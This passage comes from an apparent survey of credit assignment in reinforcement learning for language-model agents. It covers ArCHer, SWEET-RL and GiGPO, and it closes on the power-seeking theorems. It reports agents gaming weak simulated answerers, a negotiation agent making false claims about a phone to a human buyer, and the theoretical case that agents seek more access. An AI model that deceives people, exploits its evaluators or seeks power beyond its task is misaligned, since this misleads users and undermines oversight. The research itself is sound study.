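Rewarding a model only for its final answer can teach it to search too often. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train a model to answer factual questions with an optional search engine. By step 50, the model searched in nearly every episode, even for questions it could answer from memory. Eventually, almost 50% of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

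The value of information helps explain this. If a search carries no penalty and its value is never negative, the reward gives an ideal agent no reason to skip it. Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for each search, but the model also gave up searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. A penalty discourages even a useful search when the penalty is larger than what the model currently gains from the result.

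SAAS therefore makes the penalty depend on the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If it often succeeds without search, every search lowers the reward. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. In effect, this estimates how much search helps the model at that point in training. The penalties apply only to correct answers and start only once accuracy has stopped improving.

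On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1 reached 42.9% with 1.25 searches, and another method, HiPRAG, reached 49.8% with 2.19. All these questions have known answers, so there is usually something for a search to find.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones. An ideal decision-maker would have ignored irrelevant search results.

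### When the agent ignores what it finds

Information, like write access, is less useful to an agent that doesn't use it well. If the repair agent follows a perfect log only a fraction f of the time and otherwise guesses, it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5f, so the benefit of reading the log exceeds the 0.1 penalty only if f is greater than 0.2.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments to test whether the agents would use what they found. In AppWorld, which consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text stated that one command "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, but the model used the command in 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, three models found the solution file in 79–81% of attempts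 but opened or ran it in 37–50%.

The agents may have ignored some planted solutions because using them looks like cheating. But the prompt that most increased the use of planted solutions in Terminal-Bench also gave the best results on the original tasks, which suggests that the agents were overlooking useful information too.

Making agents gather more information doesn't necessarily help. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents in environments whose rules they have to discover and which later change. Forcing them to investigate more raised the average number of distinct probes from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell slightly. The agents did much better when the experimenters gave them enough evidence, so their main weakness was choosing what to investigate.

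*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on the final reward can keep a model weak at both asking questions and using the answers. A good question earns credit only if the model uses the answer, and the model learns to use answers only if its questions bring out something useful. A model that starts out poor at both therefore has little to learn from.

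Researchers trained a model to diagnose patients by asking questions, with another language model as the patient. Training raised the model's score from 41.25 to 61.00. When the researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown", the untrained model's score fell by 10.75 points and the trained model's by only 5.5. The trained model had therefore become better at diagnosis while depending less on the patient's answers.

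Their remedy keeps the final reward but shifts credit within an episode. It raises the advantage of turns that bring out new evidence and lowers that of turns that don't. It also raises the advantage of updates that move the model's stated confidence towards the right answer, and lowers it for updates that move confidence away. In a task where the model had to infer a user's preferences, the success rate rose from 18.3% with ordinary training to 80.3% with this method.

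The researchers also flipped some of these labels at random. Success was 40.0% with a tenth flipped and 65.0% with a fifth flipped, so the results vary a good deal for reasons other than label quality. Success was still 30.3% with half the labels flipped, which left them with no information about which turns had helped.

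## How does a hierarchical value function train a dialogue agent?

To credit a question before the final reward arrives, training needs an estimate of how much the answer will help the agent. In *ArCHer* (short for "Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure"), Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) trained such an estimate for whole utterances and used it to reward the policy that writes each utterance token by token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls this method the pioneering work on hierarchical credit assignment for multi-turn language agents.

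The design is a compromise between the drawbacks of three alternatives. PPO is *on-policy*, so it learns only from dialogues the current policy has just produced and then discards them. This is wasteful when every dialogue needs a person or a website to respond. An *off-policy* method can reuse old dialogues, but if each token is a step, its critic has to propagate the final reward back through hundreds of steps. Treating each utterance as a step reduces these to a few, but there are too many possible utterances for any program to compare them all and find the best one.

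### Two decision processes

ArCHer uses two decision processes. In the upper one, each step is one turn of the conversation. The state is the conversation history, the action is a complete utterance, and the reward comes from the environment.

The lower process covers a single utterance. Its state is the history plus the tokens written so far, and its action is the next token. It ends when the model ends its utterance, and the reward at that point is the upper critic's estimate of how good the utterance is.

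Only the upper process needs a conversation partner to reply. In the lower process, the policy can write a new utterance for any stored history, and the critic can score it without a reply. The lower process is in effect single-response training, except that the score estimates the reward from the rest of the dialogue.

### One training iteration

In each iteration, the current policy first generates a batch of dialogues, 128 in most of the experiments. For each turn, the program stores the history h, the utterance a, the reward r and the next history h′ in a buffer that also contains data from earlier policies.

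Training then fits Q to turns drawn from the buffer by minimizing

L_Q = E[ ( Q(h, a) − r − γV̄(h′) )² ]

This moves Q(h, a) towards the reward for that turn plus the discounted value of the next state. If the dialogue has ended, the next state's value is zero.

Next, training fits V by minimizing

L_V = E[ ( V(h) − Q̄(h, a) )² ]

Here the histories come from the buffer, but the utterances are sampled from the current policy. The squared error is smallest at the mean, so V(h) approaches the average Q of the current policy's utterances. The stored utterances would give the wrong average because older policies generated them.

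Finally, the advantage A = Q − V becomes the reward at the end of each freshly sampled utterance. With yⱼ as its j-th token, the policy's loss is

L_π = −E[ A(h, a) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | h, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ]

This is REINFORCE with a single utterance as the episode, and every token gets the same advantage. The updates can be noisy for long utterances. An optional network reduces the noise by predicting the advantage from the tokens so far, and training subtracts this prediction from the advantage at each token.

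The bars over V and Q mark *target networks*, slowly updated copies of the critics. If a critic has parameters θ and its copy has θ̄, each update sets θ̄ to (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ, where τ controls how quickly the copy follows the critic. Each critic's loss depends on the other critic, so without this delay an error in one would immediately affect the other.

The critic may also overestimate the value of some utterances, and the policy then learns to write them. ArCHer therefore trains two copies of Q and V and uses the lower estimates when computing the advantage. Suppose a strange reply is worth 0.40, and one critic estimates 0.80 while the other estimates 0.45. Taking the minimum leaves an error of 0.05 instead of 0.40. But the critics share most of one network, so they may well make the same mistake, and then the minimum doesn't help.

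### One update on a three-turn dialogue

Suppose the booking assistant has three turns and no search tool. It asks when the traveller can get to the station, then which station, and then books a train. The reward is 1 for the right ticket and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.95. Based on earlier dialogues, the target network assigns a value of 0.60 to the state after the first answer and 0.80 to the state after the second.

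| Turn | Action | Reward | Value of next state | Target for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ask about the time | 0 | 0.60 | 0 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| 2 | ask about the station | 0 | 0.80 | 0 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 |
| 3 | book a train | 1 | 0 (end) | 1 |

If Q for the first question is 0.50, its squared error is 0.0049, and training moves Q towards 0.57. A real update closes only part of the gap, but we assume this one closes all of it.

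To update V at the start of the dialogue, the policy writes four new opening utterances. One asks about the time, with a Q of 0.57, and three book a train immediately, with a Q of 0.41 each. A full update sets V to the average of the four Q values, 0.45. The advantage is then +0.12 for the question and −0.04 for booking immediately. The policy update makes every token of the question more likely, even though the question earned no reward.

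The +0.12 came from the value of having the first answer, which the critic had learned from earlier dialogues. The successful booking at the end of this dialogue did not affect it. If the assistant had booked the wrong train, the target for turn 3 would have been 0, but the question would still have received +0.12 in this update. The failure would have lowered the question's value only later, after lowering the values of the states in between.

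A new critic has to learn these values in the same way, from the end backwards. With utterances as steps, the final reward has to propagate back through three steps. If each token were a step and every utterance were 64 tokens long, that would be 192 steps.

Zhou and colleagues tried replacing these step-by-step targets with the total reward observed after each utterance. Learning was sometimes faster at first, because the reward reached early turns immediately, but it was unreliable over the whole run. The total reward depends on what the old policy did next, whereas V estimates what the current policy would do.

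### A bound on the advantage error

Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated advantages, for a critic that treats utterances as steps and for one that treats tokens as steps. Both critics learn from the same stored dialogues, with utterances of up to L tokens. The discount is γ per utterance for one and γ^(1/L) per token for the other, which amounts to the same discount over a full utterance. The theorem states that the limit on the average squared error is larger for the token-level critic by a factor of

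γ√L,

which is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 when γ = 0.95 and L = 64.

This is because each estimate relies on the next one, so errors build up over the effective horizon. That horizon is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps for utterances and about 1,250 for tokens, roughly 62 times as many. Splitting utterances into tokens also provides 64 times as many training examples, but this reduces the statistical error only by a factor of √64 = 8. The net ratio is therefore about 62/8, a little under 8.

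The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is *Bellman completeness*: applying the Q update to any value function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent exactly. The second is coverage, meaning that the stored data must include everything the policy might do, and not too rarely. Zhou and colleagues show that completeness for tokens implies completeness for utterances, so an utterance-level critic needs a weaker completeness assumption than a token-level critic, but the same coverage assumption.

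The theorem compares worst-case errors, so the token-level critic's higher limit doesn't prove that its errors are larger in practice. The ratio of 7.6 between the limits is also approximate, because the full statement in the appendix has a second error term, for which the ratio is γL^(3/4), or about 21. Finally, the proof covers a simpler algorithm that evaluates one fixed policy on several independent datasets, while ArCHer reuses one buffer as its policy changes.

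### Tests on games and shopping

Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on five tasks.

| Task | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detective Game | types commands in a text adventure to solve a murder | points for milestones, up to 360 |
| Twenty Questions | finds one of 157 words with yes/no questions | −1 for each turn without a correct guess |
| Twenty Questions Subset | does the same with 10 words | the same |
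| Guess My City | finds one of 100 cities with questions of any kind | the same |
| WebShop | searches a simulated shop and buys an item | 0 to 1, by similarity to the item requested |

The policy in most experiments was GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, and the critic was the similarly small RoBERTa-base. Every policy started from supervised training on mediocre examples. The experiments compared ArCHer with token-level PPO, imitation of the best 10% of recent dialogues, and CHAI, which uses an utterance-level critic to choose among five suggestions from a frozen policy. The ArCHer paper also reports failed attempts to get a token-level Q-learning method to work.

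The reported learning curves are medians of three runs with different random seeds. ArCHer finished ahead of the other methods on every task except Detective Game, where it matched the best of them. Imitation levelled off early. CHAI improved faster at first because ArCHer's critic needed time to become accurate, but CHAI often ended lower.

The paper claims that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient as PPO because, on Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to bring the average return just above −17, while PPO needed more than 100,000. But −17 is a poor return. The worst possible is −20, perfect play would average about −7, and imitating the whole dataset gave −16.8 in a separate experiment. The figure of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with the listed settings, which suggest that ArCHer played 128 games per iteration and left the policy unchanged for the first 20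 iterations. If so, it would have played 2,560 games before the policy began to learn. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for training, which for ArCHer included 50 critic updates in every iteration.

On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-3.5, a much larger model that was only prompted. However, the comparison used the same 100 shopping requests that GPT-2 had been trained on.

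### Learning from old dialogues

ArCHer can also train on a fixed dataset, without new dialogues. Overestimation is then more dangerous, because the policy can drift towards utterances that the dataset doesn't contain, and the critic gets no new replies to correct its estimates.

The most successful variant trains the critic with *implicit Q-learning*, which fits V towards the upper end of the Q-values instead of their average. The policy then imitates the stored utterances, giving more weight to those with high advantages. A simpler critic, SARSA, computes its training target from the next utterance in the dataset. The table gives average returns on Twenty Questions.

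| Critic | Policy training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | weighted imitation | −14.1 |
| SARSA | weighted imitation | −14.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | REINFORCE with added imitation | −15.3 |
| None | imitation of the best dialogues | −15.4 |
| None | imitation of all dialogues | −16.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning | REINFORCE | −20.0 |

With REINFORCE alone, performance quickly fell to the worst possible score. The best variant outperformed imitation of the best dialogues by only 1.3 questions per game, so most of the gap to perfect play remained.

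When ArCHer could conduct new dialogues, training on Guess My City was unstable if the buffer stored only the latest 48 dialogues. Training was more stable with larger buffers, but increasing their size beyond a certain point brought no further benefit. The extra network for token-level prediction helped a great deal on this task, where utterances are longer and more varied.

Replacing the GPT-2 policy with the larger Mistral 7B made learning much faster on the ten-word game, and Mistral needed no supervised training before reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for larger models, but it is a single comparison on the easiest guessing game.

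### What the agents learned to ask

In the ten-word game, the agent learned something close to a binary search. In one game it found that the object was man-made, ruled out machines, tools and clothing, and then narrowed it down to furniture and finally a chair. In Guess My City, it learned to open by asking for the city's main language. Since the agent loses a point on every unsuccessful turn, all Q-values in these games are zero or negative. A good question can still have a positive advantage if it saves enough later turns.

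The critic reads the history but not the hidden word w. If it is accurate, its estimate is an average over all the words that w could be:

Q(h, a) = Σ_w Pr(w | h) Q(h, w, a)

The last factor is the expected return when the word is w and the policy continues without knowing it. This is the right average for judging questions, because a critic that treated the word as already known to the player would always rate naming it above asking about it.

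In some of the Twenty Questions games it lost, the agent repeated itself. After ruling out several other wind instruments, it spent the rest of the game asking whether the object was a clarinet. Repeating a question yields no new information if the answers are reliable, so here the policy had failed to learn what its reward favoured.

The method isn't specific to questions. In the repair task with a known fault and q = 0.3, an accurate critic would assign a higher value to requesting write access than to applying the fix immediately, so ArCHer would reinforce the request in the same way as a useful question.

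Small language models played the answerers in the guessing games, and agents could succeed by exploiting their weaknesses. In Guess My City, the agent easily learned to trick the answerer into naming the city. The critic valued this move highly because the agent could then guess correctly at once. The researchers then replaced any answer containing the name with a refusal, but the answerer remained unreliable. In one published game, it denied being from London, then agreed that it was when the agent repeated the same question several times in one message. Success against such an answerer is weak evidence that an agent can question people well.

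ArCHer also needed thousands of dialogues, and Zhou and colleagues note that training with live users might allow only about 100.

### Later work on two-level training

*Q-SFT* (2024) tested the offline version of ArCHer on WebShop. ArCHer scored 0.57, only slightly more than the 0.55 from supervised training. Q-SFT, which stores Q-values in the model's token probabilities, scored 0.63.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, argue that earlier actor-critic methods for language models had not convincingly improved on standard fine-tuning. They keep a turn-level critic that can learn from old data, but it produces text instead of a number. The critic predicts how the dialogue might continue and explains what is wrong with the proposed action. The policy revises its action and then learns to produce the revised version directly. On a version of Twenty Questions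 with 1,823 possible objects, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method won 26.0% of games, compared with 17.2% with PPO and 18.4% with GRPO. The researchers did not test ArCHer itself. A numerical critic trained on the same dialogues predicted customer-service rewards more accurately than the textual one, so the text probably helped by indicating what to change.

Other researchers keep the two levels but train on-policy with PPO. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first computes an advantage for each turn and then passes it down to the tokens. It introduced this method together with a new reward, so its main results don't show how much the two levels contributed. *ERA* (2025) tested the choice of advantage method on its own. On its planning tasks, success was 65.2% with turn-level advantages, 60.4% with VAGEN's two-level method and 58.8% with token-level advantages. According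 to *ERA*, the two-level method gained little over token-level advantages because it still relies on token-level values.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives one critic separate outputs for turns and tokens. The advantages of a turn's tokens average to the turn's advantage, and the token-level estimates only redistribute credit within the turn. Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.12 and its three tokens have estimates of 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20. Subtracting the mean estimate gives −0.10, 0 and +0.10, and adding the turn's advantage gives the tokens 0.02, 0.12 and 0.22. The table compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rates on WebShop by what the critic learned to predict.

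| Credit used to train the policy | Critic trained on one level | Critic trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Turn only | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Token only | 44.8% | 67.4% |
| Turn plus token, mean not subtracted | – | 55.0% |
| Turn plus token, mean subtracted | – | 72.8% |

Turn-level advantages worked much better than token-level advantages when the critic learned only one level, as the theorem about ArCHer would suggest, but token-level advantages worked better when it learned both. So combining the levels can help, but simply adding the two advantages gave worse results than using either alone with the same critic. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 76.0% on WebShop, against 75.2% for the best method without a critic, a difference too small to settle whether a critic is worth having there.

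In *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question the need for separate models and describe hierarchical methods such as ArCHer as complex and resource-intensive. They prove that turn-level and token-level training have the same policy gradient if the discount for a turn equals the product of the discounts for its tokens. The values then also agree at the boundaries between turns, so one critic can serve both levels. In *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) similarly show that a token-level critic can have the same optimum as an utterance-level one if it applies no discount within an utterance. These results don't contradict the theorem about ArCHer, because they assume exact values and the theorem concerns errors in estimated values.

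*HiPER* (2026) sets the hierarchy one level higher, with written subgoals above the actions that serve them. On each turn, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal, such as "heat the object", or write a new one, and then chooses an action. A shared critic estimates the return from keeping the subgoal and the return from replacing it, and the difference between these estimates trains that decision.

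A written subgoal may still guide very little behaviour if the agent soon replaces it. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, trained a small model with HiPER and found that, by the end of training, it was discarding a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns in simulated household tasks and on 60% in WebShop. They added a small penalty for replacing a subgoal too early or keeping it too long. Subgoals then lasted an average of 4.0 turns in the household tasks and 2.9 in WebShop. The best success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in the household tasks and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop, though the size of these gains is uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

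## What other ways are there to credit an early turn for a later reward?

ArCHer's critic uses the conversation so far to estimate the return from a whole utterance. Other methods estimate values for single tokens, give the critic information that the agent lacks, or replace the critic with a comparison between attempts. The choice affects how quickly training can reinforce a useful early step, and one design cannot credit information gathering.

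### Learning values from recorded dialogue

Two methods from 2022 learned from recorded conversations, because trial and error with live people is slow and expensive. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, treated each token as an action. Their method, ILQL, trains a network to estimate Q and V at every token of the recorded text, while a separate language model simply learns to imitate the records. When that model writes, a program shifts its probabilities towards tokens with high advantages:

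π(a | h) ∝ π_β(a | h) · exp( β (Q(h, a) − V(h)) )

Here π_β is the imitating model and β sets the strength of the shift. With β = 4, an advantage of 0.3 makes a token 3.3 times as likely relative to a token with an advantage of zero.

Like ArCHer's best offline variant, ILQL fits V towards the upper end of the Q-values. Its loss weights an error by τ if Q is above V and by 1 − τ if Q is below it. ILQL can therefore credit a good step even when the recorded agents failed to benefit from it. For example, the recorded agents in the repair task might have read the log and then picked a fix at random. For simplicity, assume that the log is perfect, write access isn't needed and each turn is one action. The agents would have succeeded half the time, so after the penalty of 0.1, reading would seem to be worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 from guessing at once. But once an agent knows the fault from the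 log, the right fix has a Q-value of 1 and the wrong one has a Q-value of 0. With τ = 0.9, V after reading is 0.9, so reading is worth 0.8 after the penalty.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the agent asks about a hidden picture and loses a point for every turn until a program can identify the picture from the dialogue. In a harder version, the agent also lost two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". There, ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −5.91 for a method that estimated the value of only the recorded behaviour and −10.85 for plain imitation. In the original version, where the recorded questions were already close to optimal, all the methods scored about the same.

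The drawback is the long horizon, since the final reward has to propagate back through every token. In Zhou and colleagues' ArCHer experiments, ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, while imitating the best dialogues took less than a day.

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) scores whole utterances instead. Its agent sells items from Craigslist advertisements. A language model trained on human negotiations generates five utterances, a program draws five prices, and a Q-function scores all 25 combinations. The program then picks one at random, with higher-scoring combinations more likely to be chosen. Against simulated buyers, the best version closed 88.7% of its deals and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. The language model alone closed 32.9% and earned 21%. An older system with hand-designed dialogue moves earned 66%.

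Because the language model never learns from the reward, CHAI can only use the Q-function to choose among the model's suggestions. If the model would ask a useful question once in 100 utterances, five suggestions will include it about 5% of the time, however high its Q-value. Even with this limit, Snell and colleagues found that a well-tuned CHAI did about as well as ILQL on the picture game, although it took more than twice as long to reply.

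Choosing among suggestions can also favour those that influence the other person. The price a buyer agrees to depends on what the buyer believes, and Verma and colleagues point out that CHAI's reward does not encourage truthfulness. In one negotiation, CHAI told a human buyer that a phone had been used for only a month and came with a charger. The advertisement mentioned neither, though the language model might have invented such details even if no reward had been used.

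### Critics with hidden information

In a simulation, developers often know what the agent has to find out, such as the true fault or a reference solution. The critic can use this information during training even though the agent can't, because the critic isn't needed afterward. Knowing the answer makes it easier to judge whether a question is on the right track. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) shows formally that, for simple linear critics, access to the state removes errors caused by *aliasing*, which occurs when the agent's memory represents different situations in the same way.

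Giving the critic the hidden state *instead of* the history causes a different problem. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that the state alone doesn't determine the expected return, because the agent acts on its history. In the repair task, reading the log leaves the service as it was. A critic that receives only the service's state therefore assigns the same value before and after, and the usual one-step estimate of the advantage of reading is

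−0.1 + V(s) − V(s) = −0.1,

however useful the log is. A request for access does change the service's state, so the same critic can credit it. Such a critic can reinforce acquiring a resource while discouraging the agent from gathering information. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same bias in teams of agents.

Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. Suppose the agent reads the log half the time and otherwise picks a fix at random, and always follows the log after reading it. If the fault is B, the value at the start is 0.5 × 0.9 (reading) + 0.5 × 0.5 (guessing) = 0.7. Reading then has an advantage of +0.2, fix B has +0.3 and fix A has −0.7, so a lucky guess gets more credit than reading. But the agent can't yet tell the two faults apart, and if the fault is A, the advantages of the two fixes are swapped.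 Averaged over both faults, each fix has an advantage of −0.2 and reading has +0.2, which is correct.

The critic doesn't need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that its method gives unbiased policy gradients when the critic receives any extra signal that depends on the state. In the paper's experiments, critics given well-chosen signals matched or outperformed critics given the full state.

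Averaged over the two faults, training favors reading over guessing only if it uses the sizes of the advantages. Under either fault, reading ranks above one fix and below the other, so training on the rankings alone would not favor reading.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) trained language models with a critic that sees information hidden from the agent. The agent must write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a vague description. It can talk for up to ten rounds with a simulated colleague who can see the reference code. It earns a reward of 1 if its function passes ten hidden tests.

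The critic reads the conversation and the reference code. It trains on pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, learning to estimate advantages whose sum is higher for the conversation with the higher reward. For each turn, the policy then writes 16 candidate replies without seeing the reference code, and the critic ranks them. Training makes the top half more likely relative to the bottom half. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

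| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None, answering in a single response | 6.9% |
| None, with conversation | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preference training on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The full SWEET-RL method matched GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training. The reference code accounted for 9.2 points of the result, and without it, using the critic was worse than using no critic. Because SWEET-RL keeps only a ranking, it could favour lucky guesses over questions, but an agent will rarely guess all the hidden details of a function correctly. The critic also needs plenty of data. With 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL did worse than preference training on whole conversations.

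### Comparing attempts without a critic

GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. GiGPO, a refinement described in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, also compares turns that different attempts took from the same state. Neither method trains a critic. The following example uses four attempts at one repair task in which the fault is B and no fix needs write access. It leaves out the penalty for reading to keep the numbers simple.

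1. Read the log, print today's date, apply fix B. The repair works.
2. Read the log, apply fix B. The repair works.
3. Apply fix A. The repair fails.
4. Apply fix A. The repair fails.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the credit each turn gets when training compares whole attempts and when it compares only choices made after identical histories.

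| Turn | Whole attempts | Same history |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log | +1 | +1 |
| Print the date | +1 | 0 |
| Apply fix B after reading | +1 | 0 |
| Apply fix A at once | −1 | −1 |

Printing the date gets full credit under the whole-attempt comparison because it happened in a successful attempt. It gets none under the turn-level comparison because the other attempt that had just read the log also succeeded, without printing the date. Fix B also gets none under the turn-level comparison, because no attempt tried a different fix at that point. GiGPO combines both comparisons, so printing the date would still get some credit.

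The result also depends on what counts as the same state. If the program compared only the state of the service, all seven turns would belong to one group, because reading the log and printing the date leave the service unchanged. Five of the seven turns come from successful attempts, so the group's average reward would be 5/7. Printing the date would score 0.29 above that average, the same as reading the log. As with the state-only critic, the comparison has to account for what the agent knows. But matching entire histories leaves few turns to compare in a long task. GiGPO, using one particular way of matching states, outperformed GRPO on simulated household tasks and on WebShop.

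Whole-attempt credit can still reinforce a useful early step, because the credit for a pointless step averages out over many tasks, but it is noisy. Suppose an unrelated power cut spoils half of all repairs, so that reading the log raises the success rate from 25% to 50%. Whole-attempt credit then counts against reading the log in half of the attempts that include it. An accurate critic credits the reading before the power cut happens, so the power cut doesn't affect that credit.

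The longer a task is, the more chance can affect its outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but says elsewhere that no such multiplier holds in general. It also describes a failure that the RAGEN project calls the "echo trap", in which agents trained on whole-attempt rewards ended up repeating the same actions.

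Another way to reduce the noise is to update fewer turns. CARL updates only the turns where the policy was most uncertain, and in its own tests it matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. But uncertainty is an imperfect guide to importance. If an assistant confidently books a train without checking the timetable, CARL could skip the turn where it should have searched.

### Rewards for single steps

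With a record of an expert's work, training can give feedback at every step without waiting for the final reward. *From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou et al., 2024) introduces a method called StepAgent. It puts the agent at each point in the expert's record, lets it choose an action and trains it to prefer the expert's choice. This can teach an agent to read the log first if the expert did so. However, the feedback measures agreement with the expert, so if the expert made a needless request for access, training would reinforce it as much as a necessary one.

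Other methods estimate progress. SPA-RL trains a small network to predict how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1, and credits each turn with the increase. Repeating a step earns nothing unless the estimate rises again, so this method is less likely than a fixed bonus to make the agent pursue a subgoal for its own sake. AgentPRM trains a critic to estimate the value of whole turns, adjusting each estimate toward the next one. It reports needing about an eighth as many samples as a method that estimates each step's value by running the task repeatedly from that step.

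A language model can also review a finished attempt and predict what would have happened without a particular turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cautions that developers need to check this prediction by restoring the environment and trying the alternative.

Recorded text may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose engineers can see a warning light that their records leave out. They request access exactly when the light is on, and every repair works. The requests may have helped because repairs need access when the light is on. Or access may make no difference when the light is on, while a request made when it is off would lock the service. The records would be identical in both cases. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that no method can distinguish such cases using only the text, the actions and the outcomes. An agent that learns from its own attempts avoids this particular problem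 because it can't see the light, so its choices can't depend on it.

After a turn receives credit, training still has to apply that credit to the turn's tokens. SWEET-RL's critic is a language model, and it measures a turn's advantage by how much more probable each token is under the critic than under the original model, averaged over the turn. With these differences summed instead of averaged, the trained agent's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

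### Where critics beat comparison

Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. The results are mixed. Two critics clearly beat methods without one, but both had an advantage. SWEET-RL's critic could see a hidden reference solution, and Natural Language Actor-Critic's wrote explanations of what to change. Critics with no such advantage did less well. SWEET-RL without the reference solution and PPO on Twenty Questions both scored lower than training without a critic, and VETTA's larger model was barely ahead on WebShop. These results are few, and each comes from a different training setup. Many papers also don't show how much their results vary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* found repeated training runs in only 9 of the 27 papers it audited on agents and multi-agent systems.

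### Judging an agent without running it

Value estimates can also help developers judge a new agent before it runs on a real system. *Off-policy evaluation* does this using records of other agents. The classical approach weights each recorded episode by the probability that the new agent would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old one would. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million, so a few episodes can determine the estimate.

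*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation and predicts the reward, and this repeats until the episode ends.

They tested this on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and shopping. In most tests, they ranked five versions of one agent, which acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The next best method, a variant of the classical weighting, scored 0.48, and Liu and colleagues partly attribute its lower score to rounding errors. The uncertainty is large because there were so few versions to rank, and in one household test the 95% interval ran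 from −0.91 to 1. Ranking agents by how randomly they act is also easier than choosing between two competent ones.

The method also steers the simulated observations towards ones that make the agent's later actions likely. A real server doesn't adapt to the agent like this, so the steering could make the simulation less realistic. But removing the steering reduced the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run.

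A world model is least reliable for actions missing from its records. If no earlier agent requested write access, the records don't show what that access makes possible. The simulation could then rank a new agent well on routine repairs but give little warning of what the agent would do with write access.

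## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Many different reward functions can make write access to a server worth requesting. An agent may need it whether it is rewarded for restoring a service, deleting old files or adding users. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued more generally that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. The power-seeking theorems are attempts to make it exact by counting how many reward functions favour an action that leaves more options open.

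### One end state against three

Suppose an agent can either stop at once, leaving a server's settings unchanged (end state W), or request write access and then save one of three new configurations (end states X, Y and Z). The agent stays in its end state forever and maximizes only its average reward per step, so rewards along the way don't matter.

If the reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, and ties have probability zero. Requesting access lets the agent reach three of them, so it is optimal in three quarters of draws. In general, if one action lets the agent reach n end states and the only alternative lets it reach m different ones, the first action is optimal in n/(m + n) of draws.

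This result doesn't depend on the shape of the reward distribution, but it does depend on how much weight the agent gives to rewards along the path. An agent with γ close to 0 would compare only the next state on each branch, so each action would be optimal in half of the draws. A penalty for making the request also changes the result. Suppose the agent collects the reward for its end state only once, the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the request carries a penalty of 0.1, as in the repair task. The request is then optimal in about 65% of draws, or about 27% if the penalty is 0.5.

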